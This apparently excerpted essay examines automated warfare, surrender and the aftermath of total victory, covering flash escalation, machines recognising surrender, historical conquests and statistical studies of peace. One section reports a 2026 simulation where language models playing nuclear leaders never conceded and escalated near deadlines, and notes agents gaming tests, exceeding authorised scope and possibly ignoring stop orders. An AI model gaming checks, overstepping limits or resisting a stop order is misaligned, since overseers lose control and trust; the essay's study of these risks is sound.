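Each program in this episode followed its own rule without any obvious malfunction, but the rules combined to cause a disaster. Two automated forces could interact in the same way. One side's patrol drones might move closer to inspect a radar, the other side's air defences might treat this as preparation for an attack and fire, and the drones might respond by attacking every launcher in range. Both governments would have tested their own software, but they could not have tested it against the other side's.

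A pause works in a market because all trades go through an exchange, which can refuse to carry them out. The pause treats buyers and sellers alike, and the exchanges were able to cancel some of the most absurd trades of 2010 afterwards. Armies have no such intermediary. A pause in a war usually favours the side that more needs time to reload, repair or hide, and the destruction can't be undone afterwards. Two states could agree in advance to build a pause into their software, but each would need to know that the other's machines would actually stop. Scharre sees the same problem in promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Inspectors can't check a rule inside secret software as easily as they can count missile silos.

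Competition makes the problem worse. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that decided faster but badly. Scharre finds a speed limit on war appealing but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it.

Physical distance also limits how fast a war can move. A financial trade moves only information, but a missile may need 20 minutes to arrive, and Scharre estimates that an invasion would still take days. Leaders would have time for some decisions, but not much by past standards. Germany took a week to surrender after Hitler's death, and Japan took four days to settle its terms after its first offer. A ten-hour missile exchange would leave no time for that kind of diplomacy unless the two sides had already arranged how to talk.

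Cyberspace is Scharre's main exception. Russian cyberattacks have sometimes disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and he expects people to hand control to machines there much sooner than on the battlefield. A conflict that started in computer networks could spread to physical weapons if a government thought it was about to lose its command system. An attack lasting seconds would then force a decision about missiles within minutes.

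Even a few minutes can be valuable if a person uses them well. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

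Scharre doubts that an automated system would have allowed for a sensor error in this way. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that modern language models contain a good deal of information about the stakes and about how attacks are likely to unfold. Scharre granted that such a system might get it right, but nobody has data from real surprise attacks to train it or to test how often it would. He prefers to use AI to make the case that an alarm is false, to give the people in charge a reason to wait.

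### Surrendering to a machine

Individuals may need to surrender even if their government fights on. Few soldiers would be near the front in a fully automated war, but technicians would repair machines, and some of the defeated population might take up arms. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. It also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected.

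Sparrow argues that it will be hard for machines to follow this rule. A weapon might recognise a soldier by his body heat and rifle but fail to detect that he has dropped the rifle and raised his hands. Signals of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit, so the machine has to infer what the person intends. In Sparrow's analysis, someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting, submit to the enemy, and communicate this so clearly that it would be unreasonable not to notice.

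People can also fake surrender. If a machine spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could raise theirs whenever it appeared and start shooting again once it had gone. If it were designed to guard against this trick, it might kill people who were really surrendering. Sparrow adds that a robot may be unable to take prisoners. If troops surrendered to one and nobody came to collect them, they would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Armies might then start to treat every surrender to a machine as false.

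In 2015, Sparrow thought that even the best computer vision could not yet reliably identify objects from a moving machine. That part of his argument is now dated. Scharre thinks AI could probably become better than people at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake, but that judging whether he is an enemy is much harder, since civilians in some places carry rifles for protection. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more hopeful, describing autonomous weapons as a further step towards less brutal war despite their real limitations.

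People also disagree about how well a machine must recognize surrender. Sparrow sets out three possible standards without choosing among them: the actual record of human soldiers, who sometimes shoot people who are surrendering; the record of soldiers who make every reasonable effort to avoid this; and near perfection. Someone who cares only about reducing the number of deaths should accept a machine once it does as well as real soldiers, but someone who thinks each surrendering person has a right to protection may demand more.

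Sparrow considers several ways around the problem. A person could approve each attack, but that fails when the enemy jams the link to the machine or the fighting is too fast. Troops could carry beacons that broadcast a surrender signal, but guerrillas wouldn't have them, and a soldier who had lost his couldn't surrender. Sparrow finds it more promising to limit autonomous weapons to certain kinds of fighting. Tank crews surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out, which a machine could plausibly recognise, and aircraft in flight have no widely agreed way to surrender at all.

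Machines could also be designed to attack only other machines. Sparrow objects that nobody would bother to build such restricted weapons. His objection would be much weaker if both armies were automated, because the enemy's machines would be the main targets. It would be strong again once the victor sent its machines into cities to control people.

The time between launch and attack also matters. A torpedo can run for up to 40 minutes, and if its target surrenders in that time, Sparrow calls the result a tragedy but not a crime. He says such a weapon is on a "tight leash" because a person checked the target just before firing. An unmanned submarine that hunts any warship in a wide area for months is on a "long leash", and nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered. Sparrow says he is undecided about long-leash weapons. They would also be the hardest to recall after a general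 surrender, so limiting how long they may operate would help with both problems.

Soldiers have reportedly begun surrendering to robots. Dawat Media 24, a news site, describes footage that the Ukrainian defence company DevDroid released in January 2026. Three men in white camouflage, said to be Russian soldiers, come out of an alley with their hands up and crouch on instructions from a loudspeaker on an armed ground robot. DevDroid has an obvious interest in impressive footage. The robot reportedly uses AI, but the same report says human operators have so far stayed in control of Ukraine's ground robots. A person watching through the camera therefore probably recognised the surrender and decided not to shoot. The same caution applies to Ukraine's claim that it captured a position with robots and drones in April.

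These captures weaken one of Sparrow's points, since a robot with a loudspeaker and a gun can at least direct prisoners towards people who will guard them. But they are not evidence that a machine could judge a surrender by itself.

### Would an AI commander concede?

Governments might let AI systems advise on how to fight a war, or direct large parts of it when events move too fast for people. Such a system would need to recognise when to give up. The most detailed test so far is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

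On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and only the side that suffered the accident knew what had happened.

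Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After one side took a nuclear-level action, anything from an alert to a strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

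All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a smaller attack by GPT-5.2. Claude never chose all-out war, although it threatened to in most of its games. In one game against itself, it wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four games against the other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it won six of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end. This is worrying if the losing side in a war can calculate when its last machines will be gone, because that date would work like a deadline. But restraint didn't lead to concessions. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling for 40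 turns, and the side that was slowly losing territory never offered a concession.

Earlier experiments had similar results. Payne cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Another study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

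Simulations like these are weak evidence about how an AI system would behave in a real war. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side took the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two, so a side that made a concession nearly always lost ground. Territory mainly determined who won, and the rules gave a side nothing for saving its population, although that is the main reason a real government would surrender. The instructions also described leaders who worried about their credibility or enjoyed taking risks, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A model that played such a role well would be reluctant to back down. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and developers have since released newer models.

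Still, the losing side had hundreds of chances to make a small concession and never did. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI commander would surrender at a sensible point just because its developers trained it to be helpful and harmless. A government could avoid relying on the AI's judgment by keeping the decision to surrender for itself, in which case the machines would only have to obey.

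The machines may not obey an order to stop, either. AI agents have often exploited loopholes in tests to score well without doing the task as intended, and in 2026 developers disclosed that some agents had exceeded their authorised scope. Exceeding a task's limits is different from ignoring an order to stop, but a commander giving that order would also be relying on the software to stay within limits. A safer design would stop a weapon without relying on its software, for example through a separate circuit that cuts power to the trigger. The enemy would then look for a way to activate that circuit.

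## What total victories in the past led to

When a state can no longer resist, the victor decides how much of the defeated society survives. Rome destroyed Carthage, while the United States helped rebuild Japan and later became its ally. Six cases help explain why victors have chosen so differently, and five questions apply to each: what the victor wanted, whether the losers could surrender collectively, whether the victor had a use for them, who could restrain the victor, and how long the result lasted. Six hand-picked cases cannot show how common each outcome is, so statistical studies of many wars are also needed, although they have a serious flaw too.

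### Carthage, 149–146 BC

Rome defeated Carthage in 201 BC and took its overseas empire, its elephants and all but ten of its warships. Carthage had to pay Rome for fifty years and ask permission before going to war in Africa. By the time it finished paying, it was rich again. Numidia, a neighbouring kingdom allied to Rome, had been seizing Carthage's land, and Carthage then fought back without permission. Rome declared war in 149 BC.

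The Carthaginians surrendered without conditions almost at once. According to the Greek historian Appian, the Romans first demanded 300 children from leading families as hostages. They then demanded the city's weapons, and Carthage handed over 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. The Romans waited until they had the weapons to reveal that they meant to destroy the city and that its people must move about 15 kilometres inland, which would ruin a city that lived by sea trade. The Carthaginians refused, turned their temples into workshops and, in Appian's account, made 300 swords and 100 shields a day.

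The Carthaginians held out for three years. In 146 BC Roman troops took Carthage street by street, sold about 50,000 survivors into slavery and demolished the city. The Carthaginian state never returned, though a Roman colony later grew up on the site.

Carthage shows how badly a surrender can go when the loser gives up its weapons before it knows the terms. It also shows that a disarmed population may not be helpless, because the Carthaginians still had their craftsmen and walls. Historians disagree about why Rome wanted the city destroyed, and have suggested fear of its recovery, greed for its land, worry that Numidia would take it, and commanders' desire for glory. No foreign power could have stopped Rome, which had already beaten the other large kingdoms of the Mediterranean. The senator Scipio Nasica argued for leaving Carthage alone but lost the debate.

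### The Mongols and cities that submitted

When Genghis Khan's armies invaded Central Asia and Iran in 1219, they usually plundered cities that surrendered but spared the inhabitants, while cities that resisted risked a massacre. Herat surrendered in 1221, and the Mongols killed the garrison but spared the townspeople. After the city rebelled, they returned and killed nearly everyone.

Surrender did not always save a city's people. Merv surrendered in 1221 on a promise of mercy, but the Mongols slaughtered most of its people, keeping a few hundred craftsmen. Medieval writers put the dead at over a million, which is hard to believe for a city of that size, but nobody doubts that the massacre happened. The Mongols stood to gain from being known for sparing those who surrendered, yet they still broke their word when a commander saw some advantage in it.

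Conquerors sometimes spared the defeated for the taxes they could pay. Around 1230, some advisers to Ögedei, Genghis's son and successor, wanted to clear the farmers out of northern China and turn their fields into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an official who had served the previous dynasty, replied that those farmers could supply 500,000 ounces of silver a year, as well as grain and silk. Ögedei let him try, and the taxes came in. In 1233 Yelü saved the people of Kaifeng, whose long resistance would normally have condemned them, by arguing that the city's craftsmen were too valuable to kill. This account comes from a flattering biography of Yelü.

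For decades no outside power could restrain the Mongols. Their empire began to break up in the 1260s because Genghis's grandsons fought each other. Mongol rule lasted until the 1330s in Iran and 1368 in China, where a rebellion ended it.

### Paraguay, 1864–1870

Paraguay's dictator, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil in 1864 and Argentina the following year. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay then signed a treaty in which they promised to fight until they had removed his government. They also divided up the land that Brazil and Argentina disputed with Paraguay. They declared in the treaty that the war was against the government and not the people, but this gave López no reason to stop. He met the Argentine president in 1866 to discuss peace, but he would not give up power, and the allies would not make peace unless he did.

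By the end of 1868 Paraguay had lost most of its army, and the allies occupied its capital in January 1869. López retreated into the interior, executed hundreds of people he suspected of plotting against him, and filled his ranks with boys. Nobody else could surrender for the country while he lived, so the war ended only when Brazilian soldiers killed him in March 1870.

Historians still argue about how many Paraguayans died. Vera Blinn Reber (1988) thought older writers had greatly exaggerated the pre-war population, and estimated a loss of about 9 to 18 percent. Thomas Whigham and Barbara Potthast (1999) used a newly found census from 1870 and put the loss at 60 to 69 percent. Reber and others answered that census officials in a ruined country could easily have missed many survivors. On any of these estimates, hunger and disease probably killed far more people than the fighting did.

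If the higher figures are right, Paraguay lost a larger share of its people than almost any other modern state in a war, though extermination was not among the allies' stated aims. The allies wanted land, free passage on the rivers and a new government, and had little need of Paraguayan workers. Paraguay survived partly because neither Brazil nor Argentina wanted the other to absorb it. Brazilian troops left in 1876. Two years later the American president, Rutherford Hayes, acting as arbitrator, awarded Paraguay a large area that Argentina had claimed. Paraguay has not fought a war against any of the three allies since.

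### The Herero and Nama, 1904–1908

In January 1904 the Herero rebelled against German rule in what is now Namibia. The German commander, General Lothar von Trotha, defeated them at Waterberg in August, and tens of thousands of men, women and children fled into the desert with their cattle. German troops blocked the way back to the waterholes. In October, when the Herero could no longer threaten his army, Trotha announced that his men would shoot any Herero found inside the colony, armed or not. He refused to negotiate, so Herero leaders could not surrender on behalf of their people even if they wanted to.

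The Herero's usefulness to the colony did not save them. Theodor Leutwein, the governor, objected that the settlers needed them as herders and labourers, but Trotha had the authority and ignored him. In Berlin, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the Kaiser that Trotha's order was un-Christian and would damage Germany's economy and reputation. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the general staff, sympathised with Trotha's aim but thought Trotha lacked the means to achieve it. The Kaiser withdrew the order in December, about two months after Trotha gave it.

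The Germans sent the surviving Herero to camps, where forced labour, hunger and disease killed close to half the prisoners. The Nama had begun their own revolt in October 1904. Many surrendered on terms in 1905 and 1906, but the Germans later sent large numbers to a camp on Shark Island, where most died. A count in 1911 found about 15,000 Herero, down from perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 before the war, and fewer than 10,000 Nama, down from about 20,000.

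Germany controlled the colony only until 1915, when South African troops conquered it during the First World War, but the loss of Herero and Nama land lasted much longer. In 2021 the German government acknowledged the killings as genocide.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

The Allies wanted to disarm Germany and Japan and replace the institutions that had taken them to war. Some American officials wanted to go further, and in 1944 the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, proposed stripping Germany of its heavy industry. Former president Herbert Hoover reported in 1947 that Germany could live as a farming country only if 25 million of its people died or moved away. By then the United States wanted German coal and factories to help Europe recover, and both former enemies on its side against the Soviet Union.

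Japan's government was still in place when the country surrendered in 1945 and then carried out American orders, while Germany's government collapsed and the Allies governed the country themselves. Most officials, engineers and teachers remained in both countries, and both peoples had voted in competitive elections before dictators or the military took power. The American occupation of Japan ended in 1952, and West Germany joined NATO, the Western military alliance, in 1955.

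This is the most successful of the six cases, but the occupation was harsh in places. The Soviet Union carried off German factories and used prisoners of war as forced labour. Around 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe, and hundreds of thousands of them died. Competition between the two superpowers gave each a reason to treat its own part of Germany better than it otherwise might have. Neither Germany nor Japan has started a war in more than eighty years, although American troops have been in both countries throughout that time.

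### Iraq after 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove Saddam Hussein and the banned weapons it wrongly believed he had. Baghdad fell in three weeks. There was no general surrender, because Saddam hid and most Iraqi units went home. In May the American administrator, Paul Bremer, dissolved the army and barred senior members of the ruling party from public jobs. Hundreds of thousands of trained men lost their pay, while looters emptied arms depots that the Americans had too few troops to guard.

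An insurgency began in Iraq within months and grew into a civil war. James Quinlivan, a RAND researcher, had found in the 1990s that difficult occupations often needed about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq's 25 million people, that meant about 500,000. The United States had about 150,000 soldiers there. It withdrew in 2011, after losing almost 4,500 soldiers, then returned in 2014 when the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul.

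Washington needed Iraqis to govern, police and rebuild the country, so killing or expelling them would have defeated its purpose. American voters, allies and the law also restrained it. Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, contrasts the failure in Iraq with the Allied occupation of France from 1815 to 1818, which achieved its aims. He treats the occupier as an employer who depends on the local elite, and asks how much that elite loses by cooperating. Bremer's orders made this loss very large for the people who had run Iraq. Peace inside Iraq lasted less than a year, but the change of regime has endured. Saddam's party has never returned to power, and no Iraqi government has invaded a neighbour since.

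### What separates the six

| Case | Victor's aim | Could the losers surrender as a body? | Use for the people | Who could restrain the victor | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carthage | The city gone | Yes, but Rome then raised its demands | As slaves | Nobody outside Rome | Permanently |
| Cities under the Mongols | Obedience and tribute | Usually | Craftsmen, taxpayers, soldiers | Nobody for decades | About a century or more |
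| Paraguay | Land and a new government | Not while López lived | Little | Rival victors | Borders still hold |
| Herero and Nama | Control, then extermination | The Herero could not | Labourers | Berlin, belatedly | German rule until 1915 |
| Germany and Japan | Disarmament, new institutions | Yes | Industry and allies | Voters and rival victors | More than 80 years |
| Iraq | A new government | No | Needed to run the country | Voters, allies, law | New regime survived, peace did not |

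Being useful to the victor helped the farmers of northern China and the workers of western Germany, but it did not protect the Herero from a commander who wanted them dead. Usefulness protects defeated people only if the person deciding their fate cares about what they produce. Outside powers restrained victors more dependably when those powers had selfish reasons to do so, as Brazil and Argentina did.

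Rome destroyed Carthage and the United States helped rebuild Japan, and both rivalries ended for good. The length of a peace therefore does not show how the victor treated the losers. Most of the statistics measure only how long peace lasted, so they cannot distinguish harsh treatment from generous treatment.

### Wars between states

Terms that a victor imposes tend to last longer than terms the two sides negotiate. Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, studied the periods of peace after 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. They distinguished a dispute's outcome, such as a victory or a stalemate, from its settlement, which could be imposed, negotiated or absent. Imposed settlements were the most stable. Once the analysis accounted for the type of settlement, the outcome had no significant effect.

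A state can win a border clash and withdraw without imposing terms, and on this evidence such a victory does little to prevent the next clash. But the sample includes threats and minor skirmishes as well as wars, so it is less informative about what follows a total defeat.

Replacing the enemy's government is the most thorough way to impose terms. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) examined every period of peace that followed a ceasefire in a war between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when the victor had changed the loser's regime. This effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference, which suggests that the loser's government matters more than the agreement. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* cites this study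 and the examples of Germany, Italy and Japan to argue that imposed regime change removes military threats.

The political scientist Alexander Downes reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *Catastrophic Success* (2021), which covers leaders whom foreign powers removed between 1816 and 2008. He finds that regime change makes civil war in the target country more likely, makes the new leader more likely to lose power violently, and does not generally improve relations with the state that intervened. He gives two main reasons. An invasion can break up an army without disarming its soldiers, who can then start an insurgency. A leader installed from abroad also has to please both a foreign patron and his own people, who often want opposite things, so he risks either a revolt or a quarrel with the patron.

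Imposing democracy does not reliably solve this problem. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Downes and Jonathan Monten found that removing only a regime's leader was the approach least likely to produce democracy. Building new institutions worked better, but only where economic and social conditions already favoured them. Most targets lack the favourable conditions that Germany and Japan had.

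The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different outcomes. Lo and his co-authors ask whether the same states go back to war after a ceasefire. Downes also counts civil wars, coups and smaller disputes, and includes regime changes that did not follow a war. Iraq fits both findings, since it stopped threatening its neighbours but then descended into civil war.

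Some victors abolish the loser's state. About half the countries on a world map from 1816 no longer exist, and Fazal, in *State Death*, asks why some disappeared while others survived. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, explains that states caught between two rivals were especially vulnerable because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. She found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Paraguay was both weak and caught between rivals. The Correlates of War project, which maintains a standard list of states, omits Paraguay from 1870 to 1876, but the country came back.

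Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and sometimes enforced, as when it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Such a norm gives much less protection against a state that no coalition can defeat, or against the state that used to enforce it.

### Wars within states

After a complete conquest, the victor and the defeated may have to live under one government, as the two sides do after a civil war. Civil wars are therefore a useful comparison, even though armies of machines would more likely fight for different countries. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* reports that negotiations settled 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20 percent of civil wars. Most of the other civil wars ended with the losers dead, expelled or beaten into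 giving up. Peace deals succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce them and usually failed otherwise, as the commitment problem predicts.

Monica Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* covers 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007. The table shows how often fighting resumed after those that had ended by the early 2000s.

| How the war ended | Wars | Resumed | Share that resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
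| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

War resumed after 12 percent of all victories. Toft estimates that a victory cut the chance of renewed war by 24 percentage points, after adjusting for the number of deaths, the intensity of the fighting, and whether the war concerned ethnic or religious identity or territory. Rebel victories seem to account for most of this reduction. That is hard to explain if peace lasts because the loser has been crushed, since a defeated government should be no easier to crush than a defeated rebel army. Toft argues that a lasting peace requires benefits for cooperating as well as a believable threat of punishment.

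These numbers are small. If two of the five failed settlements had held, settlements would have broken down 13 percent of the time, about as often as victories. When Toft added a measure of national income, the effects of rebel victories and negotiated settlements were no longer statistically significant, though she had no income data for more than half the cases. Like Toft, Caplan and Hoeffler (2017) found in *Why Peace endures*, a later study of 205 periods of peace since 1990, that negotiated settlements broke down more often than military victories. They add that statistics don't explain well why peace lasts.

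Peace after a victory can also be terrible for the losers. Licklider (1995), in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*, examined 91 civil wars to test the idea that peace lasts after a victory because the losers' organisation is destroyed, while a shared government leaves each side able to fight again. He found support for this only in wars over identity, where victory was also more likely than a settlement to be followed by genocide. An outsider trying to minimise violence in such a war would therefore have to choose between a greater risk of another war after a settlement and a greater risk of genocide after a victory.

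### When victors kill

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010) reports that mass killing occurred in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 and in none of the 23 wars between states. It explains the difference with a model in which a ruling group has to share public revenue with another group. Killing or expelling that group leaves more for the rulers but reduces what the country produces.

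An invented example shows how the model works. A country has 60 people in the ruling group and 40 in a minority. Each person pays 1 in tax, oil brings in another 50, and the minority must receive at least a fifth of the total. The ruling group can therefore keep 120 of the 150. If it drives the minority out, it keeps everything, but the total falls to 110, so it loses 10. If oil brings in 200 instead, the ruling group keeps 240 of 300 while the minority stays and 260 once the minority is gone. The larger oil income, which doesn't depend on the minority's work, gives the ruling group a reason to drive the minority out.

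The model also implies that outsiders who try to protect a minority can endanger it. Suppose oil again brings in 50, but foreign pressure raises the minority's share from a fifth to two-fifths. The rulers now keep only 90 if the minority stays, against 110 without it, so a rule meant to help the minority has made its removal profitable. Protection of this kind needs a credible penalty for killing as well as a rule about sharing.

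Esteban and colleagues expect mass killing to be more likely where natural resources are abundant, productivity is low and the state is weak. Machine industry would resemble the oil in the example, because it would bring in revenue without the minority's labour. Under the model, massacres are less likely in wars between states, because the victor usually has no common budget to share with the losers. If the victor annexed the losers' country and had to share its income with them, they would lose that protection.

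The absence of mass killings in 23 wars also offers only limited reassurance. If the true rate were one in ten, a sample that size would still have about a 9 percent chance of containing none. The period leaves out the Second World War, when Germany and Japan murdered millions of civilians in countries they had invaded. Few wars between states since 1960 have ended with one country in full control of another's population, and even fewer with no outsider able to object.

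### Why the averages can mislead

Comparing wars that ended in total victory with other wars creates a selection problem, because the two groups differed before the wars ended. A badly organised rebel group is easy to defeat and would also struggle to start another war. A strong group is more likely to get a settlement, and more able to resume fighting if it is unhappy with the terms. Victory may therefore appear to cause peace when both result from the loser's weakness.

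Total victory can seem to prevent renewed war even when it has no effect, if weak losers are both more likely to be totally defeated and less likely to fight again. Suppose that, however a war ends, a weak loser has a 10 percent chance of fighting again and a strong loser has a 40 percent chance. Out of 100 wars, 50 have weak losers and 50 have strong ones. If 40 of the weak losers and 10 of the strong ones suffer total defeat, war resumes after 8 of those 50 victories, or 16 percent. The other 50 wars end in settlements, and 17 of those break down, or 34 percent.

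Civil wars that ended in victory differed from those that ended in negotiated settlements. In Toft's sample, the victories came after five and a half years of war on average, and the settlements after more than fourteen. Mason (2007), in *Sustaining the Peace After Civil War*, points out that poverty, the type of government and ethnic divisions help determine whether a civil war starts and can also bring it back. He cites average battle deaths of 170,706 in wars that ended in victory and 87,487 in those that ended in a settlement. Toft's figures show a much smaller gap, about 71,000 against 54,000, so the size of the difference depends on which wars a researcher counts.

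Settlements are also hard to compare with victories from the Cold War because they cluster in the 1990s, when the superpowers had stopped arming their clients. According to Toft, victories ended at least three-quarters of civil wars in every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s, but only 41 percent in the 1990s. Howard and Stark, in *How Civil Wars End*, attribute the change to a new international expectation that civil wars should end in negotiation.

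Similar problems affect the studies of imposed terms and regime change. A state that can dictate terms is usually much stronger than its enemy, and may stay stronger for years, so that imbalance, rather than the terms, could be keeping the peace. Selection can also make regime change look worse than it is. Downes and Monten note that weak or poor countries are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democracies afterwards, and many of them would have been unstable without an invasion. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as income or the number of deaths, but nobody has a good measure of how much two enemies distrusted each other.

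The most serious difficulty in applying this record to automated war is that a large lead in machines might bring total victory in wars that would previously have ended in a deal. The losers would then include well-organised, determined peoples who used to be too hard to conquer. Past victories provide little evidence about such peoples, because they seldom suffered total defeat. Toft's data also exclude any war in which the stronger side suffered less than 5 percent of the deaths, a rule meant to leave out massacres. A side that fought only with machines might win a civil war without losing anyone, and her data would then exclude that war.

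### What automation would change

Yelü Chucai argued for sparing the farmers of northern China because they could pay taxes. His argument would have failed if machines could have worked the land, or if Ögedei had wanted pasture more than silver. The craftsmen of Merv and Kaifeng would also have lost their special value if machines could have done their work. But automation would remove only the victor's need for people's work. The losers' own machines could still produce tribute, and leaving people in charge of those machines might take fewer resources than replacing those people.

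The order against the Herero would have been far more dangerous in an automated war. Schlieffen doubted that Trotha had the means to carry it out, but a force of drones able to search the desert would have removed that doubt. Berlin took two months to withdraw the order, by which time soldiers on horseback had killed a great many people. Machines might have killed everyone in that time. Bülow's worries about religion and Germany's reputation could still have led him to act, but only if he heard about the order in time.

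In Iraq, robots could have made up for the shortage of troops by guarding the arms depots and patrolling the roads from the first week, and American deaths would not have limited how long the occupation could last. It is less clear that robots could have identified the right people to arrest. The insurgents lived among the population, and American soldiers often depended on Iraqi informants to identify them. Better surveillance might have reduced the need for informants, but it would not have given Iraq's former officers a reason to accept the new government.

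Automation would have changed little about how the war in Paraguay ended. López could have kept an automated army fighting just as stubbornly, and the allies would still have refused to make peace with him. Perhaps fewer boys would have died in battle, but hunger and disease would have killed people for as long as the war kept them from farming or drove them from their homes. Brazil and Argentina would still have disputed who should control Paraguay, since that dispute was about territory and rivers.

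A modern government could make Carthage's mistake just as easily. If it handed over its machines and factories, it might have less chance of recovering than Carthage had, because advanced computer chips are harder to make in a converted temple than swords are. Simple drones would be closer to swords in difficulty.

Germany and Japan are harder to judge. The United States would still have wanted to keep both countries out of Soviet hands because of their location and resources, but their people were also part of their value. West Germany later supplied twelve army divisions to NATO, and German and Japanese workers rebuilt two of the world's largest economies. A victor with automated soldiers and workers could have held the same territory against the Soviet Union without needing either population to be prosperous or friendly.

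## Whether the peace after an automated victory would hold

After winning an automated war, the victor could govern the losers, or leave them free and promise not to abuse its power. If it stopped short of total victory, it could agree on limits with a rival that still had its own forces. Each of these arrangements would be stable only if nobody able to overturn it had a reason to.

### Occupation without soldiers

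Holding a hostile country has always taken a great many people. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) explains that the number of troops needed depends on the size of the population, not on the number of guerrillas, because the occupier has to protect the inhabitants from insurgents and cut off any help they might give the insurgents. The forces in Malaya in 1952, and in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years, had 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, a ratio the Americans fell far short of in Iraq. At that ratio, occupying a country of 40 million would take 800,000.

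Quinlivan reported observing this ratio in particular cases. According to *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (Goode, 2010), an American field manual later treated it as the usual minimum, apparently because of Quinlivan's article. The two articles together show a much wider range of ratios.

| Case | Security forces per 1,000 people | Same ratio for 40 million people |
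|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany after 1945 | 2.2 | 88,000 |
| Indian Punjab, 1990s | 5.7 | 228,000 |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 800,000 |
| French Algeria, at the peak | Nearly 60 | Nearly 2.4 million |
| Chechnya, 2003 | Over 150 | Over 6 million |

Germany needed so few troops because the Germans offered essentially no resistance. Goode's colleagues at the Center for Army Analysis, a US Army research office, found that more violent insurgencies require more troops. From 42 insurgencies, they calculated a minimum of 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 people, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016). So 800,000 troops is plausible for a country that fights back hard, but far too high for one that has given up.

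An army also needs several soldiers for each one deployed. Quinlivan calculates that if a third of a force is deployed at a time on six-month tours, each soldier gets a year between tours. Keeping 800,000 soldiers in the field would then take a force of 2.4 million. Robots would need repairs but not home leave, so if each were out of service a quarter of the time, about 1.07 million would be enough.

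Quinlivan thought some countries had too many people for any outside force to control. Mass-produced robots might remove that limit. At 20 robots per 1,000 people, policing all 8 billion people on Earth would take 160 million robots, which is fewer than the number of vehicles the world builds in two years. Nobody has yet built a robot that can do a police officer's whole job, but if somebody does, the size of a country's population will not be enough to prevent an occupation.

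### Resistance under constant watch

Goode reports that occupiers need fewer troops when more of them come from the country itself. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time security personnel were police, most of them local. A robot force would have no local members. It could speak the language and film every street, but it would still have to identify its enemies.

Identifying insurgents is difficult even for a very accurate system. Suppose 20,000 of the country's 40 million people belong to the resistance, and a surveillance system identifies 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Its list would contain about 420,000 people, fewer than one in twenty of them insurgents. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, the list would still contain about two innocent people for every insurgent. An occupier that arrested everyone on the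 list would give many families a new reason to resist. It could instead have cheap drones follow them all until it knew more, which no human police force could afford to do.

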